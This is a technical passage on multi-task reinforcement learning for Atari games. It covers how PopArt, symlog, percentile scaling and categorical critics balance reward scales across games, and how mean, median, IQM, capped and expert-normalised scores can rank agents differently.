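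$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z$$

A value of 10 becomes 2.4 and 1,600 becomes 55, so large rewards still count for more than small ones. But the function is the same for every game, so it cannot correct for how often each one gives rewards. It changes the average returns in the table from 9.90 and 0.198 to 2.40 and 0.097, which is still a 25-fold difference.

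## Normalising returns game by game

PopArt adapts to each game, unlike clipping and value compression. It keeps a running record of each game's returns and uses it to rescale that game's updates. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced the method for agents that learn one game, and Hessel and colleagues extended it to an actor-critic agent that learns 57 games at once.

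### How PopArt rescales an update

Take one game first. The critic no longer outputs a value in points. It outputs a normalised value *n*, and the agent converts this into points with a shift μ and a scale σ:

$$v(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu, \qquad n(s) = w \cdot f(s) + b$$

Here $f(s)$ stands for the features that the lower layers compute from the screen, and *w* and *b* are the weights of the critic's last layer. The shift follows the mean of the game's returns and the scale follows their standard deviation, or spread. After each rollout the learner moves two running averages slightly towards the latest return *G*:

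$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta G, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta G^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

Hessel and colleagues set β to 0.0003, so the averages mostly reflect roughly the last 3,300 rollouts of the game. At 20 steps per rollout, that is about 74 minutes of play. Training includes over 38 days of play per game, so the averages can easily adjust as the agent improves.

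The critic's weights θ and the policy's weights η then both learn from normalised returns:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma} - n(S_t)\right)\nabla_\theta\, n(S_t)$$

$$\Delta\eta \propto \left(\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma} - n(S_t)\right)\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Since $v = \sigma n + \mu$, the bracketed term equals $(G - v)/\sigma$, which is the ordinary error divided by the spread of the game's returns. An error of 500 points in a game with a spread of 1,000 becomes 0.5, and so does an error of 1 point in a game with a spread of 2.

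The critic's updates to the lower layers shrink by a factor of σ² instead of σ, because normalisation makes both the error and the last-layer weights that multiply it during backpropagation smaller by a factor of σ. This cancels the effect that van Hasselt and colleagues found with plain gradient descent, where doubling the targets quadruples the updates to those layers.

### Keeping predictions unchanged

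Rescaling on its own would cause a new problem. Whenever μ or σ changed, every prediction of the critic would change too, including the accurate ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment. If the statistics move from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the new weights are

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Suppose the last layer has a single weight *w* = 2 and a bias *b* = 1, and the game's returns have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. For a feature value of 3, the normalised value is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, so the prediction is also 7. As the agent gets better at the game, the mean rises to 10 and the spread to 5.

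1. The new weight is (1/5) × 2 = 0.4.
2. The new bias is (1 × 1 + 0 − 10)/5 = −1.8.
3. The normalised value becomes 0.4 × 3 − 1.8 = −0.6.
4. The prediction is 5 × (−0.6) + 10 = 7, as before.

With the old weights, the prediction would have jumped to 5 × 7 + 10 = 45. The correction works for any feature value because σ′w′ = σw and σ′b′ + μ′ = σb + μ.

### Separate critics and a shared policy

If all 57 games shared one mean and spread, the games with the largest returns would set the scale for the rest. Hessel and colleagues therefore give each game *i* its own mean $\mu_i$, spread $\sigma_i$ and critic output. A rollout of *Pong* changes only the *Pong* statistics, but it also updates the policy weights, which all the games share, using the *Pong* scale.

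The learner needs the task index only in training, to pick the right statistics and critic output. The policy never receives the index, so it has to identify the game from the screen. On Atari it can use only the last four frames, because Hessel and colleagues used a recurrent layer, which would let the agent remember earlier frames, only on DeepMind Lab.

### Results on 57 games

Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA on all 57 games with and without PopArt, and ran each version with and without reward clipping. Both versions had the same policy network, used 11.4 billion frames and were tuned with population-based training. The table gives median human-normalised scores. Random starts begin an episode with a random number of idle steps, and human starts begin it from a position in human play.

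| Agent | Clipped, random starts | Clipped, human starts | Unclipped, random starts | Unclipped, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 101.5% | 107.0% | 93.7% |

Without clipping, the ordinary agent learned nothing in at least half of the games. PopArt lost only 3.7 points from random starts when clipping was removed, so its scores depend much less on clipping. Hessel and colleagues describe both PopArt agents, clipped and unclipped, as the first single agents to pass median human performance on the full set of games, but the unclipped agent falls a little short from human starts.

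Human starts halve the ordinary clipped agent's median but lower the PopArt agent's by only about 9 points. The PopArt agent's skill seems to carry over better to positions it did not reach by its own play.

The statistics differ widely between games. Without clipping, the mean return in *Crazy Climber* rises above 2,500, while in *Bowling* it never passes 15. In *Crazy Climber* and *Q-bert* the statistics grow by several orders of magnitude during training, and in *Q-bert* they also fall when the agent's performance drops.

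PopArt also gives the critic 57 outputs instead of one, so the extra weights could have produced some of the gain. Hessel and colleagues tested this with an agent that had the separate outputs but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, both with and without clipping, so the gain came from the normalisation.

The ordinary agent was therefore held back because some games influenced its training more than others, not only because it lacked capacity. A larger network might still have raised both scores.

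PopArt also helped outside Atari. On 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, it raised the mean score, with each task capped at 100%, from 60.6% to 73.5%. It scored higher in all three repetitions.

PopArt's results don't show that the network shares skills across games. A network that learned 57 separate skills would also benefit from PopArt, because without it the games with large returns would account for most of each update. The results even weaken one argument for sharing. If a network of this size can reach human level in half the games once the updates are balanced, it may have enough room to learn many games separately.

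Hessel and colleagues' agent scored higher than 57 DQN experts that used the same number of frames in total. DQN is an older and weaker method, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training. Reactor, which learned each game separately, had a median of 187%. A cleaner test would compare the multi-task agent with PopArt experts that had the same network and the same number of frames per game.

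### Where PopArt has trouble

PopArt sets its scale from recent returns, so one extreme reward can distort it. Schaul and colleagues found that when the score counter in *Asterix* reset, producing a reward of −1,000,000, PopArt's scale jumped and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed.

Their alternative, return-based scaling, divides each error by a σ that depends on everything the agent has seen so far in the game:

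$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{V}[R] + \mathbb{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The first term is the variance of the rewards. The second is the average squared return multiplied by the variance of the discount, which is not zero because the discount drops to 0 on the last step of an episode. The two example games from the discussion of clipping give a reward of +1 every 10 steps and every 500 steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps, σ is about 0.43 for the first game and 0.046 for the second, so dividing by σ scales up the sparse game's errors about nine times as much as the other game's.

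Schaul and colleagues compared the two methods in their ten-head agent, again on one game at a time. PopArt did almost as well as the other method overall but had a much lower median.

Very small returns are another difficulty. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test of PopArt on *Catch*, a small game in which a paddle catches falling objects, with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Over 12 runs at each scale, the agent scored 0.97 with the ordinary rewards and 1.00 with the large ones, but only 0.005 with the small ones.

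This may be because a running average of squares rises much faster than it falls. With the β of Hessel and colleagues, a single return of 1,000 raises the scale from 1 to about 17, but shrinking it from 1 to 0.001 takes about 46,000 updates. The *Catch* agents trained for only 2,000 iterations.

If the agent has never scored in a game, σ can sink towards its lower limit, which Hessel and colleagues set at 0.0001. At that limit, a first reward of 1 would be scaled up to 10,000. Hessel and colleagues update the weights before the statistics, so the scale adjusts only after the first update, but they limit the damage by capping the total size of each update. Schaul and colleagues warn that an unusually large reward must enter the statistics before the agent learns from it. Hessel and colleagues also considered updating the statistics first but found it unnecessary.

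Equal scales also do not guarantee equal progress. PopArt gives updates of similar size to a game that the agent has nearly mastered and one that it has barely begun. The same kind of normalisation is now in use for language-model agents that train on several tasks. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that subtracts each task's mean and divides by its spread within every batch. This equalises the size of the updates but ignores how much each task's policy still explores and how mature it is.

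### Logarithms and percentiles

A simpler approach is to compress large numbers without keeping any statistics. DreamerV3, the single-game agent whose techniques Sullivan and colleagues tested, uses the symlog function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives it together with its inverse:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right)$$

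A return of 2,500, about the level of *Crazy Climber*, becomes 7.8, and a return of 15, the ceiling in *Bowling*, becomes 2.8. This shrinks the gap between them from more than 160-fold to less than threefold. The square-root function that Pohlen and colleagues proposed would leave it at about 23-fold.

Symlog leaves small values almost unchanged, so it helps less when rewards are sparse. It turns the average returns in the two example games, 9.90 and 0.198, into 2.39 and 0.18, which still differ by a factor of 13.

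The logarithm also distorts averages. Suppose a state leads to a return of either 0 or 1,600 with equal probability. The true value is 800, but the average of the two logarithms is 3.69, which converts back to only 39. A critic that learned the average of compressed returns would therefore undervalue risky states. DreamerV3 avoids this by predicting probabilities for a set of possible values, spaced increasingly far apart, and averaging those values in points instead of logarithms.

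For the policy, DreamerV3 uses a measure of spread based on percentiles. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent, lists this among its robustness techniques, and *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the settings. The scale *S* is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time, and the agent divides the policy's errors by

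$$\max(1, S)$$

Rare extreme returns hardly affect percentiles. If 1% of returns are 100,000 and the rest lie between 0 and 50, the standard deviation is about 9,950, while *S* is at most 50. Unlike percentile scaling, PopArt would shrink the errors on this game's ordinary returns almost to nothing, because it divides by the standard deviation.

With a lower limit of 1, the agent shrinks large returns but never magnifies small ones. This keeps it from amplifying noise in games with hardly any rewards, but in a multi-task agent the limit would also leave those games with very little influence on the shared weights.

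DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every game but trains a separate network on each, so each game gets its own *S*. A multi-task agent would need to keep a separate *S* for each game, which requires the task index during training, as with PopArt. *ARROW* avoids this by fixing its scale factors before training. *ARROW* also tested an automatic non-linear rescaling, but this lowered the scores of single-task agents.

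### Predicting a distribution over value bins

A more recent approach has the critic output a set of probabilities instead of one number. The researcher divides a range of possible values into bins, for example 51 evenly spaced bins from −10 to 10. For each action, the network assigns a probability to each bin, and the value estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities. Learning then resembles classification, in which a network learns to pick the right category.

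The target is still a single number, so the learner has to turn it into probabilities. The "two-hot" method splits it between the two nearest bins, with more weight on the nearer one. HL-Gauss instead centres a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. For a target of 3.1, and with the usual width for the curve, the result is:

| Bin | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
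|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2.4 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 2.8 | 25% | 32.2% |
| 3.2 | 75% | 47.2% |
| 3.6 | 0% | 14.9% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 1.0% |

The network trains with the cross-entropy loss, which compares the target probabilities $p_i$ with the predicted ones $\hat p_i$:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log \hat p_i$$

With cross-entropy, the error signal at each output is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which always lies between −1 and 1. A game with large returns therefore cannot dominate the updates as much as it can with squared error, where a prediction off by 1,000 produces a signal 1,000 times as large as one off by 1.

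Scale is still a problem with bins, because one range has to suit every game. Even with clipped rewards, a game that gives +1 every 5 steps has an average return of about 20, which is outside a range of −10 to 10. In the sparse example game, the average return of 0.198 is about half the distance between neighbouring bins, so good and bad states have very similar targets. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, let the network learn the range during training. Their method matched HL-Gauss agents with a preset range on most continuous-control tasks and did better on some.

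### Classification with many variants and many games

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared squared error with classification on a wide range of tasks. With one network per game, the classification method HL-Gauss beat squared error in about three quarters of 60 Atari games. Two-hot, another classification method, did worse than squared error, so how the learner spreads the target across bins matters.

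Their multi-task experiments trained one IMPALA agent on 63 variants of *Asteroids* and another on 29 variants of *Space Invaders*. Each agent trained for 15 billion frames, with networks ranging from under 2 million weights to 44 million, and they ran each experiment five times. HL-Gauss beat squared error in both games. On *Asteroids*, the larger networks with squared error peaked early and then got much worse, while the HL-Gauss networks kept improving slightly with size. With the largest network, HL-Gauss scored roughly twice as high as squared error across the multi-task experiments.

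They also trained one network to play 40 different games from recordings of agents that had each learned a single game. The HL-Gauss version with 80 million weights scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result. The experiment needed so much compute that they ran each configuration only once.

These gains may have little to do with balancing games. Variants of *Asteroids* probably differ much less in their returns than *Crazy Climber* and *Bowling* do, yet HL-Gauss still helped. Farebrother and colleagues looked for the cause in single-game experiments and found two main factors:

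- **Noise.** HL-Gauss beat squared error with sticky actions but only matched it without them. Its scores also fell more slowly when the researchers added random noise to the rewards.
- **Moving targets.** In ordinary training, the values that the critic has to learn change as the policy improves. When the critic instead learned the values of a fixed policy from recorded play, most of the advantage disappeared.

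The second factor is also related to the changing scale of returns, since returns in a game rise as an agent improves. In a separate test, researchers trained a network to predict numbers from images and similarly raised all the numbers in stages, from an offset of 0 to 32. The network gradually lost its ability to fit the new numbers quickly when trained with squared error, but did much better with classification.

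### Combining classification with scaling for each game

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* combines classification with a separate scale for each task. It records the largest absolute return so far in task *i*, $\bar G_i$, and multiplies the task's rewards by

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{\bar G_i + \lambda_i}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the top of the range, here 10, and $\lambda_i$ allows for a bonus that some of the agents receive for varied behaviour. If the largest return so far is 50 and there is no bonus, a reward of 1 becomes 0.2, and every return fits within the bins. This maximum never falls. With unclipped rewards, a single counter reset in *Asterix* would shrink a later reward of 50 points to 0.0005.

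When the rewards themselves are scaled, the critic doesn't need a separate output for each game. The agent instead learns a list of 32 numbers for each task, called a task embedding, and adds it to the network's input. Its policy therefore depends on the task index during play, unlike the PopArt agent's.

The researchers tested the loss on nine tasks in which a simulated humanoid learns to move. With plain squared error, the size of the errors and updates varied a great deal between tasks. It varied less when they also scaled the returns, and least when they combined scaling with classification. Most of the method's total improvement, about 62%, came from the larger network.

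The full method also learned the 26 games of Atari 100k. The multi-task agent had a mean human-normalised score of 84.9%, against 66.7% for networks that learned one game each with the same method. However, the multi-task agent scored lower in 15 of the 26 games. (One of the 15 is *Ms. Pacman*, where the single-task score is identical to the one for *Kung Fu Master* and looks like a misprint.)

Much of the higher mean comes from *Boxing*, where the score rose from −0.1 to 45.1. The human player scores only 12 points more than random play in that game, so *Boxing* alone accounts for about 14.5 points of the 18.2-point rise in the mean. The multi-task agent did much worse in *Bank Heist*, where the score fell from 960 to 105, and in *Q-bert*, where it fell from 4,781 to 1,955.

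The researchers kept the number of updates per step fixed, so the multi-task agent made about one twenty-sixth as many updates as the 26 separate networks combined. Less training on each game may explain some of its lower scores. They did not test the loss, the reward scaling and the network size separately on Atari, so the scores there don't show how much each contributed.

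## Combining scores across games

An agent that plays 57 games gets 57 scores, which researchers usually combine into one number. The method of combining them determines how much a gain in one game counts against a loss in another, so choosing a method means deciding what counts as general ability. Someone who wants an agent that doesn't do very badly at any game needs a different summary from someone who wants the highest total.

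The choice between mean and median can change which agent ranks higher. On the 26 games of Atari 100k, Pu and colleagues' single agent had a slightly higher mean than 26 separate agents (39% against 38%) but a lower median (16% against 21%). They take the higher mean as confirmation of the single agent's overall advantage. On 18 control tasks with simulated bodies, the single agent had a lower mean (770 against 787) but a higher median (887 against 875). There they call the median particularly informative about a generalist agent, though the median favored the separate agents on Atari.

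### Four averages of the same eight scores

Suppose an agent's human-normalised scores in eight games are 0, 5, 20, 60, 100, 150, 400 and 2,000%.

- The **mean** is the total divided by eight: 2,735 / 8, or 342%.
- The **median** is the midpoint of the two middle scores, 60 and 100, which is 80%.
- The **capped mean** counts every score above 100% as 100%. The total falls to 485, and the average to 61%.
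- The **interquartile mean** (IQM) leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest: (20 + 60 + 100 + 150) / 4, or 82.5%.

The differences are clearer when the scores change. The table shows the effect of doubling the agent's best score to 4,000%, or of raising its three worst scores to 50% instead.

| Summary | Original | Best score doubled | Three worst raised to 50% |
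|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 342% | 592% | 358% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Capped mean | 61% | 61% | 76% |
| IQM | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90% |

The mean rises far more in the second-to-last column than in the last, and the median doesn't change in either, although most people would say the agent became more general in the last column.

The IQM became common after Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They objected that a few outlying games can dominate the mean, and that the median stays the same even if the scores on nearly half the games are zero. Their version pools all the runs before trimming, so with five runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle half of 130 scores. They also proposed the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 100%, or 100% minus the capped mean. For the eight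 scores above, the gap is 39%.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses the interquartile mean (IQM) on Atari 100k, and names *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* as games that would otherwise inflate the mean. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) show that several agents with a mean human-normalized score of about 100% on the 26 games beat the human player in only 8 to 11 of them.

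These summaries can disagree even when each result is statistically clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares IMPALA with its variant IMPALA-Macro on 56 Atari games. The variant has a higher mean (1,801% against 1,655%) but a lower IQM (269% against 317%), and the 95% confidence intervals are well apart on both measures. The variant did better on the games with very high scores and worse on those in the middle of the range.

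Trimming can also hide important failures, because they may fall in the discarded quarter. *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration in mazes and other simulated control tasks, reports that on one measure, one version of its method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median. That version collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the IQM left those runs out.

### Averages against a target

Sharma and colleagues designed their metrics for multi-task agents. They divide the agent's score $a_i$ in each game by a single-task expert's score $T_i$, and combine the ratios for *k* games in four ways:

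$$p_{am} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{T_i}, \qquad q_{am} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \min\left(\frac{a_i}{T_i}, 1\right)$$

$$q_{gm} = \left(\prod_i \min\left(\frac{a_i}{T_i}, 1\right)\right)^{1/k}, \qquad q_{hm} = \frac{k}{\sum_i \max\left(\frac{T_i}{a_i}, 1\right)}$$

Sharma and colleagues describe four ways to combine an agent's scores across *k* games, all based on the ratio of the agent's score to an expert's in each game. They reject the plain average of these ratios because an agent can score 1 by being *k* times as good as the expert in one game and scoring zero in the rest. The figure they report most prominently is the average after each ratio is capped at 1. The other two are the geometric and harmonic means of the same capped ratios.

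The harmonic mean averages how many times better the expert is than the agent in each game, then inverts the result. A game in which the expert is 100 times better adds 100 to the sum, while a game in which the agent matches the expert adds 1. The next table is for an agent that matches the expert in five of six games and scores poorly in the sixth.

| Score in the sixth game | Capped mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
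|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of target | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10% of target | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 1% of target | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

The capped mean can never fall below 0.83 here, however badly the agent plays the sixth game, but the harmonic mean falls towards zero.

On MT4, *Enduro* raised the uniform agent's plain average to 132. That agent ranks first by this metric but last by harmonic mean, at 0.0000008. The ranking of two bandit agents trained on MT1 without the experts' scores as targets also depends on the metric. The agent with doubling targets has a higher capped mean than the agent with human targets (0.661 against 0.616) but a lower harmonic mean (0.175 against 0.311).

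The harmonic mean is zero if any game's score is zero, so it cannot distinguish an agent that scores zero on one game from an agent that scores zero on ten. It is also sensitive to trivial differences between very low scores, since going from 0.1% to 1% of the target can raise it tenfold.

The gap-rule agent's published geometric mean on MT6 is 0.870 and its arithmetic mean is 0.741. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The ratios also do not subtract the score of random play, so an agent that pressed buttons at random would get full marks in *Krull* and *Kangaroo*, both of which are in the 21-game set. The target for *Krull* is 1,025 points, while random play scores 1,598 according to *Mixture-of-World Models*. In *Kangaroo* the target is 26 and random play scores 52.

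### Two agents with the same median

Suppose a steady agent scores 80% in each of 12 games, while a lopsided agent scores 0% in five of them, 80% in two and 200% in the other five.

| Summary | Steady agent | Lopsided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80% | 80% |
| Mean | 80% | 97% |
| IQM | 80% | 93% |
| Capped mean | 80% | 55% |
| Geometric mean, capped | 80% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean, capped | 80% | 0% |

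The median is the same for both agents, while the mean and the IQM favour the one that has learned nothing in five games. The IQM drops three of that agent's five zeros, and the two scores of 200% it keeps more than outweigh the other two zeros. If the lopsided agent's best scores were 120% instead, its mean would be 63% and its IQM 67%, so both would favour the steady agent. Agarwal and colleagues are right that zeros in nearly half the games pull the IQM down sharply if the other scores stay the same. In a multi-task agent, the other scores may rise, because neglecting five games leaves more capacity and practice for the other seven.

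Only the capped metrics always penalise an agent for neglecting some games, however well it scores in the others. The capped mean is the easiest to interpret, but it doesn't rise when an agent improves in games where it already beats the human, even if the agent triples its scores there.

Lim and colleagues propose a compromise. They divide the 26 games of Atari 100k into 13 where earlier agents did well against the human and 13 where they did badly, take the mean score in each group, and combine the two means harmonically:

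$$\text{Sym-HNS} = \frac{2\,\mu_{AO}\,\mu_{HO}}{\mu_{AO} + \mu_{HO}}$$

Here $\mu_{AO}$ is the mean for the games that favour agents and $\mu_{HO}$ the mean for those that favour humans. Suppose one agent has group means of 0.1 and 11, and another has 0.2 and 10. The ordinary mean ranks the first agent higher, 5.55 to 5.1, but Sym-HNS ranks the second higher, 0.39 to 0.20. In the paper's comparison, the agent with the highest overall mean, 146%, was the worst on the games that favour humans, with a 21-fold gap between its two group means. The grouping is based on the average scores of four particular agents, so different agents might produce different groups. *Boxing* can still dominate its own group, because each group uses an ordinary mean.

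A performance profile plots the fraction of runs that score above each threshold, instead of giving a single number. At a threshold of 10%, the steady agent's curve is at 100% and the lopsided agent's is at 58%. Lim and colleagues point out that the usual plot covers such a wide range of scores that the low end, where neglected games show up, is hard to see.

### Weights and votes

Every summary so far weights the games equally before any trimming, so the choice of games affects how much each kind of game counts. This matters most when the list includes variants of the same game. An ordinary average over the six-task paddle set described earlier, which has *Pong* and five versions of *Breakout*, gives *Breakout* five sixths of the weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by averaging the variants of each game first, which would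 give *Pong* and *Breakout* half the weight each.

Another approach ignores the size of the scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the rankings with voting rules. Games with large scores therefore can't dominate the result, and the method requires no human reference scores. But a one-point win on a game counts as much as a tenfold win, so the rankings cannot measure how much performance an agent lost by training on many games.

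The games also don't have to be weighted equally. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) compares Atari agents when an adversary chooses the game weights that suit them worst. Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, came out strongest, and it had also come first under nine voting rules with equal weights. But a multi-task agent that neglects a few games would probably do much worse under adversarial weights than under equal ones.

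### Human or expert as the yardstick

A human-normalised score measures how well the agent plays. It does not measure what joint training did, because the human reference has nothing to do with how the network trained. An expert-normalised score replaces the human with a single-task expert:

$$\text{expert-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}$$

If the expert used the same method, the same number of frames of that game and the same test conditions, a figure of 100% means that joint training did not affect the score in that game. A figure below 100% means that joint training lowered the score, and a figure above 100% means an improvement.

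The game scores in *Mixture-of-World Models* illustrate the difference. The experts here are its own reruns of STORM.

| Game | Expert | Multi-task agent | Human-normalised | Expert-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 81 | 79 | 658% | 98% |
| Frostbite | 366 | 859 | 19% | 264% |
| Kangaroo | 3,512 | 2,014 | 66% | 57% |
| Seaquest | 557 | 431 | 0.9% | 74% |

Joint training more than doubled the agent's progress in *Frostbite* and made no real difference in *Boxing*, although human-normalized scores make *Boxing* look like a success and *Frostbite* a failure.

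Expert-normalised scores still have to be averaged, and the result depends on which average is used. *Freeway* is excluded because both the expert and random play score zero there. Over the other 25 games, the mean is 106%, the median 100% and the geometric mean 92%. Depending on the average, joint training therefore raised scores by 6%, made no difference or lowered them by 8%. The geometric mean is the most natural for ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out, whereas the ordinary mean of 200% and 50% is 125%. But it is more sensitive to a few very low ratios, such as 12% in *Demon Attack*, where the expert barely beat random play.

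The choice of expert affects the combined score at least as much as the choice of average. The multi-task agent is ahead of the reruns in 13 of the 25 games, but it is ahead of the scores that STORM originally reported in only five, and the median falls to 88% when those scores are used. Weak or unlucky experts can make joint training look beneficial, which is a reason to report their human-normalised scores as well.

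### Starts, seeds and checkpoints

Test conditions can change the result as much as the choice of average. In the 57-game experiments of Hessel and colleagues, human starts halved the ordinary agent's median but barely lowered the PopArt agent's, so there is no fixed conversion between random and human starts. Sticky actions also affect agents unevenly, because they mostly hurt agents that have memorised a sequence of moves. A table that includes results with and without them therefore mixes scores from different tests. For example, Agarwal and colleagues note that the original Rainbow results came from a single run per game without sticky actions, while their own comparison at 200 million frames uses sticky actions on 55 games.

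Scores vary between runs of the same method, so the number of seeds (independent training runs) matters. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical study would have found. With the median, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Most published results used three or five. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For one algorithm, SPR, the expected median differed by 3 percentage points between five runs and 100 runs, which is over a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. The main statistical argument for the IQM is that it gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

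The recommended confidence interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs with replacement separately for each game, recomputes the summary, and repeats this many times. This suits single-task agents, whose runs on different games are independent. But one run of a multi-task agent produces the scores for all the games, so five seeds on 26 games give 130 scores from only five networks. A bad seed may lower many scores at once, and resampling each game separately would then make the interval too narrow because it ignores this correlation. If games compete within the network, so that one score rises when another falls, the interval may be too wide. Resampling whole networks would preserve these correlations, but five is a very small number to resample from.

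Researchers must also choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to test. Some report the final network's score, and others report the best score at any point in training. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that switching between such rules changed scores by more than the real difference between algorithms. The agent CURL had appeared to beat an older agent, DER, but DER scored far higher than CURL's published result when tested by CURL's rule.

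Choosing a multi-task agent's best checkpoint separately for each game can give an average score that no single network achieved. Suppose an agent scores 80% in one game and 20% in another at one checkpoint, and the reverse at a later one. The best scores average 80%, but the network at each checkpoint averages only 50%. The practice would also hide forgetting, as in the baseline that Pu and colleagues trained on eight games, where the *Seaquest* score rose and then collapsed. *Mixture-of-World Models* uses the final checkpoint for every game, with 100 test episodes and five seeds.

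## What it would mean for an agent to share structure

A good score on many games, however researchers combine it, can seem to support four different claims:

1. One network can hold all the games.
2. It holds them in fewer weights than separate networks would need.
3. The agent learns each game from less data, or plays it better, because it also trains on the others.
4. The agent learns new games faster than an untrained network would.

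Evidence that an agent shares structure in one sense is often not evidence that it does so in another. Distillation can compress policies for many games into a small network, but it doesn't reduce the practice needed, because every game still requires its own expert. Training on two versions of *Breakout* together may speed up learning on both without helping the agent learn *Seaquest*.

### The argument from limited capacity

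Each step in the usual argument that an agent shares structure across games is weaker than it looks. The argument is that one network with limited capacity plays all the games, so it must use the same features (the patterns that its inner layers detect) in many of them, and has therefore learned structure that the games have in common.

The network doesn't play every game well. For example, the multi-task agent of Espeholt and colleagues fell far short of its expert in *Breakout*. A game that the agent plays badly may use very little of the network.

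Capacity is always finite, but 57 games may not come close to filling it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, trained agents on lists of object positions instead of images. Each agent had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and received the horizontal and vertical position of every moving object in the last two frames. On eight games these agents did at least as well as agents that learned from pixels. For a game with ten moving objects and 18 actions, such a network has

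$$40 \times 64 + 64 \times 64 + 64 \times 18 = 7{,}808$$

weights, leaving out a few constants. Fifty-seven of them come to about 445,000, under a third of the weights in one DQN network. The sum leaves out the work of finding the objects on the screen. Still, the part of a network that decides what to do may be small enough to store separately for every game.

The step from limited capacity to reuse has the most direct evidence against it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. They then found the weights that each sum needed by learning a mask, an on-off switch for every weight. When they removed all the weights that the first sum needed, a feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time and a recurrent network lost no accuracy, so the networks had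 learned addition separately for each pair.

In another experiment, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled differently for each task. A new first layer for each task could have undone the shuffle, and the tasks could have shared the remaining layers. Instead, the networks shared few weights between tasks until they ran out of unused ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks don't easily route signals from different places to the same weights. The results show that reuse is not automatic, but they don't show that Atari agents fail to reuse features, because these were small networks trained on labelled examples. Even a network with no unused weights might play some games badly, or learn a cruder version of each, instead of sharing weights between them.

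Reused features need not reflect anything the games have in common. When one network learned both addition and multiplication through the same inputs and outputs, the two tasks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Sharing depended more on using the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the tasks were. In a typical multi-task Atari agent, all games use the same image input and the same 18 action outputs, so some sharing at both ends is likely even between games with nothing in common.

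Csordás and colleagues also point out that two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights, in which case the neuron only carries signals. This weakens the evidence of Sharma and colleagues, who tested neurons rather than weights. Switching off a neuron cuts every connection through it, so it would hurt performance on two games that both use it, even if they had no weights in common.

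### A network of 57 separate parts

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a "big-switch approach" to building a system that does many things. A robot looks at the table, detects a chess board or a bridge game, and starts the program for that game. The same design works for Atari. Put 57 single-task experts side by side in one network and add a small recogniser that identifies the game from the screen:

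$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{57} g_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of the expert for game *i*, and $g_i(s)$ is 1 if the screen *s* comes from that game and 0 otherwise. This is one network with one set of weights, and it needs no task index. If the recogniser makes no mistakes, the network plays each game as well as that game's expert, so its expert-normalised score is 100% on every game. But it shares nothing between games, has slightly more weights than the experts combined, took just as much practice as they did, and has no part for a 58th game.

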